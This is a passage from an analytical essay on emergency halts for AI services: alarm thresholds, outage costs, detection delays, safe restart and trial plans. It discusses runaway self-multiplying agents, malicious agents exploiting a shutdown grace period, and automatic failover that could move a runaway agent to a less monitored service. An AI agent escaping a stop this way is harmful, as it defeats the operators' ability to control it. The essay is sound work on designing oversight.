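| Slow the fastest-growing accounts | $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| Stop the service for an hour | $500 million | $100 million | 17% |

In the earlier base-rate example, emergencies happen once a decade and the trigger catches half of them. With 53 false alarms a year, only 0.1 percent of alarms are real, which justifies only paging someone. With one false alarm every two years, 9 percent are real. Slowing accounts then has an expected benefit of about $8 million per alarm, while stopping the service has an expected loss of $46 million. Slowing is justified even on this weak signal because it prevents a fifth as much harm as stopping, at a hundredth of the cost.

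Once slowing is an option, a full stop has to be better than both slowing and doing nothing. Compared with slowing, a stop prevents another $400 million of harm and costs another $99 million, so the probability of a real alarm needed to justify it rises from 17 to 20 percent. Slowing accounts also gives the provider time to look for a second signal. In the earlier example, an independent signal raised the share of alarms that were real to about 43 percent, which would be enough to justify stopping.

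The answer also depends on whose losses the provider counts. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $4.6 million an hour, so its customers would bear most of the $100 million loss. In an emergency, most of the damage might fall on people who are not customers.

### What outages have cost

The closest thing to a real emergency halt began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

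*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 as a natural experiment, measuring the code changes submitted by developers who use Claude Code. The finding in its title implies that these developers' output fell little when they lost the better model. That is encouraging for a pause limited to one model, but the developers could switch to another Claude model, which they could not do if the whole service stopped.

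Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT removed a whole service, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian GitHub users' work, and less experienced users improved. But *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect what investors expect as well as what firms have lost, so both results can be right. The ban also came before agents were widely used, and a business whose agents work unattended probably has more to lose.

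Short outages have measurable effects too. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during ChatGPT outages. The drop shows that some of these investors depend on ChatGPT, but it isn't obviously a loss, since some of the missing trades may have been bad.

For hospitals, the best available figures measure the benefit of AI tools rather than the harm from losing them. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) reports that 1,744 US hospitals had AI documentation tools by mid-2025. According to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a study of five academic medical centres associated such tools with 0.49 more visits a week per clinician. If the effect reversed, a one-day halt affecting 10,000 clinicians would mean about 980 fewer visits. A sudden loss could be worse,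 because staff would have to change their routine in the middle of a clinic.

Averages are a poor guide for emergency services. A benefits office can answer most letters a day late, but a call centre that uses a model to translate for people reporting fires needs a substitute immediately. A provider could exempt such customers from a pause, but attackers would then have a reason to steal their API keys. A rival's model may not be available as a substitute, because it may be down at the same time. This happened on September 3, though Walker (2026) called the overlap unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

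There is little evidence overall on how losing access to AI models affects users. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) points out that most research studies people while they have access. A provider could get better evidence by asking its largest customers what an hour without service would cost them.

### Many false halts for one catastrophe

Someone who fears a catastrophe could accept these costs and still want the trigger to stop everything on weak evidence. If a full stop would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it would be worthwhile under the decision rule if just 1 alarm in 10,000 were real. Even the trigger with 53 false alarms a year would be well worth using, because those false alarms would cost about $5.3 billion a year and the trigger would prevent an average of $50 billion in losses.

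The trouble is that this calculation assumes the trigger stays on. Suppose the operators disable it after five false halts. At 53 a year, that takes about five weeks, and the average number of emergencies the trigger catches before then is:

5 × (0.05 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.005

A trigger with one false alarm every two years would last nearly a decade and catch an average of about 0.5 emergencies, 100 times as many as the looser trigger. The larger the catastrophe, the more it matters that the trigger is still running when it comes, which is a reason to prefer the stricter trigger. However, the comparison assumes that both triggers catch half of emergencies, and the stricter one would catch some of them later or not at all.

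A law could forbid operators to switch the trigger off, but keeping customers from leaving would be harder. If each false halt drove 2 percent of the remaining traffic to services without a trigger, about a third of the original traffic would be left after 53 halts. Forrester's *Total Recall*, published after the Fable 5 suspension, already urges companies to explore running models locally and using providers in other regions as backups.

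The trillion-dollar figure is also easy to misuse, because L is the loss the halt would prevent, which may be far smaller than the loss people fear. If dangerous agents could continue on another service, stopping one provider might prevent only 1 percent of the damage, or $10 billion. About 1 alarm in 100 would then have to be real, and the sensitive trigger would fail the test. A possible catastrophe is still a good reason to use cheap responses on weak evidence and to spend money on making a full stop less harmful.

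### Whether a halt would arrive in time

The response to an alarm has to come early enough to prevent harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, treats circuit breakers as a problem of control with incomplete information. In the paper's model, nobody can observe an agent's level of risk directly, and monitors take noisy readings of it at intervals. At some unknown moment the agent may start behaving harmfully, after which its risk drifts towards a limit. When the readings make harmful behaviour seem likely enough, a controller slows the agent or reverses its actions.

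The controller succeeds only if:

detection delay + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. The average detection delay is:

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ D)

Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and D measures how much each reading reveals about the change. In one example, a trading agent would breach its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every tenth of a second detect the problem in about 3.5 seconds. With the same settings but a check every 30 seconds, they would take more than 17 minutes.

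For a volume trigger that checks once a minute and is allowed one false alarm in 10 million, the formula gives a delay of about 33 minutes when volume rises by one standard deviation (D = 0.5). This is close to the 29 minutes for the cumulative sum described earlier. If a duty officer then takes half an hour to decide, a population of agents that doubles every five minutes will have grown another 64-fold. At least the milder restrictions therefore have to be automatic in that kind of emergency.

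Nagaraj and Lee also recommend monitoring what agents attempt, because slowing a group of agents reduces the number of requests they complete. If the provider counts only completed requests, the alarm may clear while the agents are still trying to multiply. Counting attempts avoids this, provided the software separates new attempts from retries.

They argue that no runtime control, however good the monitors are, can reduce the probability of an action that takes effect instantly and cannot be undone, such as sending a payment. Only preventive measures can, such as denying the agent access to payments. But they assume that runtime controls do not affect how often such actions occur, which seems too strong an assumption for a full stop. If runaway agents have a 1 percent chance each minute of doing something irreversible, the chance over an hour is about 45 percent. Stopping them after ten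 minutes would cut it to about 10 percent, even if nobody could predict when the action would happen.

Nagaraj and Lee's practical advice still holds despite this objection. A mandatory delay before an action becomes final gives the controller time to stop it. If a bank held large payments from agents for ten minutes, even a slow alarm could prevent some of them. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative figures, and they describe fitting the model to real systems as the main open problem.

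### Stopping and restarting safely

An abrupt stop can itself cause damage. For example, an agent moving a company's records might be stopped after deleting the old copy but before finishing the new one. Perez compares such cases to chemical plants, where trained operators shut down equipment in a set order because a sudden shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent. The provider could similarly give agents a minute to complete or undo tasks already under way. A malicious agent would use that minute too, so agents should be limited to a short list of steps that the customer has approved in advance. Software should also record each completed step, because otherwise an agent may pay the same invoice again when it resumes.

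In stock markets, the expectation of a halt may help cause one. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the magnet effect. In their model, investors who fear being unable to trade during a halt sell early, which pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers it. They also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the data broadly fit the model, with sharper price swings and more trading as prices approached the limit.

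An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes China's especially bad experience in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5 percent fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the second limit seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later it hit both limits again, the session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule. The market was already fragile, so the timing alone does not prove that the rule caused the falls. Other evidence is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and South Korea, and one that found US bond futures prices tended to reverse instead.

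AI customers cannot see a provider's total traffic, so they have less warning than investors. But they would notice their own requests slowing, and might respond by submitting urgent jobs early or launching extra agents, which would raise the count that the trigger monitors. A provider could weaken the incentive to rush by promising to keep queued work through a pause.

Current cloud guidance could make dangerous agents harder to stop by helping them move to another service. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises customers to cut off any outside service that keeps failing. Its example limits are errors on 50 percent of calls within 60 seconds, or five timeouts in a row. It also recommends switching automatically to another model when the first is unavailable. This makes sense in an ordinary outage, but in an emergency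 pause the same software could move a runaway agent to a less closely monitored service within seconds. Providers could agree on an error message that means "do not send this work elsewhere", though it would work only with software designed to follow it. The AWS limits are based on errors and timeouts, so they don't show how much activity is dangerous.

A pause creates a backlog of requests that the service must clear when it restarts. Suppose a service can handle 100,000 requests a minute and normally receives 80,000. A one-hour pause leaves 4.8 million requests waiting. With spare capacity of 20,000 a minute, the service needs four hours to clear them, or two if half the customers give up.

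Checking whether the service has recovered adds to its load. In AWS's example, the check runs every 30 seconds. A million agents checking that often would send 2 million requests a minute, 20 times the service's capacity. AWS recommends that a customer's agents share a record of which services are down, so that they don't each have to check. If the million agents belonged to 10,000 businesses and each business sent one check every 30 seconds, the total would be 20,000 requests a minute.

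Restarting only some of the machines can slow everyone down. In simulations of a single machine's failure and restart, *LUMEN* (2026) found that the wait for the first word of an answer rose from about one second to more than four until the machine was working again, and that requests on the other machines also slowed. A provider should therefore readmit customers only as fast as its machines come back, starting with the most urgent uses.

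Someone also has to decide when the danger is over. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping systems. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. Anthropic set a better example with Fable 5 by restoring access in stages, after training a classifier to block the method of misuse that had worried the government. A volume trigger needs separate rules for ending a slowdown and ending a full stop. A slowdown could expire after 15 minutes unless the duty officer renews it, which limits the damage from a false alarm. A full stop should last until a named person has evidence that the cause is gone, since an automatic restart would also restart the dangerous agents.

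### A trial before deployment

The trial should test the response as well as the alarm. The pass marks below are examples for a trigger that slows accounts automatically but needs a person's approval for a full stop.

| Stage | What engineers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the rule on a year of past logs, including launches and outages | No more than 12 false slowdowns and no false recommendation to stop |
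| Silent run | Connect the rule to live traffic for three months without letting it act | No false slowdowns |
| Simulated emergencies | Add 59 different surges of multiplying agents to recorded traffic | Detects all 59 while the agents are still below half of ordinary traffic |
| Restart rehearsal | Halt and restart a test copy of the service under realistic load | No lost or duplicated payments, normal waiting times within four hours and no second alarm |

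The replay will probably make the trigger look better than it is. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that designers who rely on data from a period without circuit breakers can badly underestimate how often a new breaker will go off, because people in that period had no halt to anticipate. Engineers should therefore repeat the replay with some work moved earlier, as if customers were rushing to finish it before a pause.

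Three months without a false slowdown would show that the true rate is probably below 12 a year. That rate may be tolerable for slowdowns but would be far too high for full stops. It would take 30 years without a false stop to show that they happen less than once a decade, so the example leaves the decision to stop to a person. If an emergency could develop faster than that person could respond, the provider might allow an automatic stop when an independent signal confirms the alarm, even though the false-alarm rate would remain unproven.

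The number 59 has a similar basis. If the trigger missed 5 percent of surges like those in the test, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching 59 in a row. The engineers who invent the surges should not set the threshold. They should also include a few quiet attacks that the trigger will almost certainly miss, so that nobody takes a pass to mean that the trigger protects against attacks in general.

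Rehearsals have to continue after deployment. AWS recommends testing recovery every quarter by deliberately causing failures in a system that customers do not use. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* also warns against storing emergency instructions for agents in a system that depends on those agents. The duty officer needs a copy of the restart plan they can read when every model is off.
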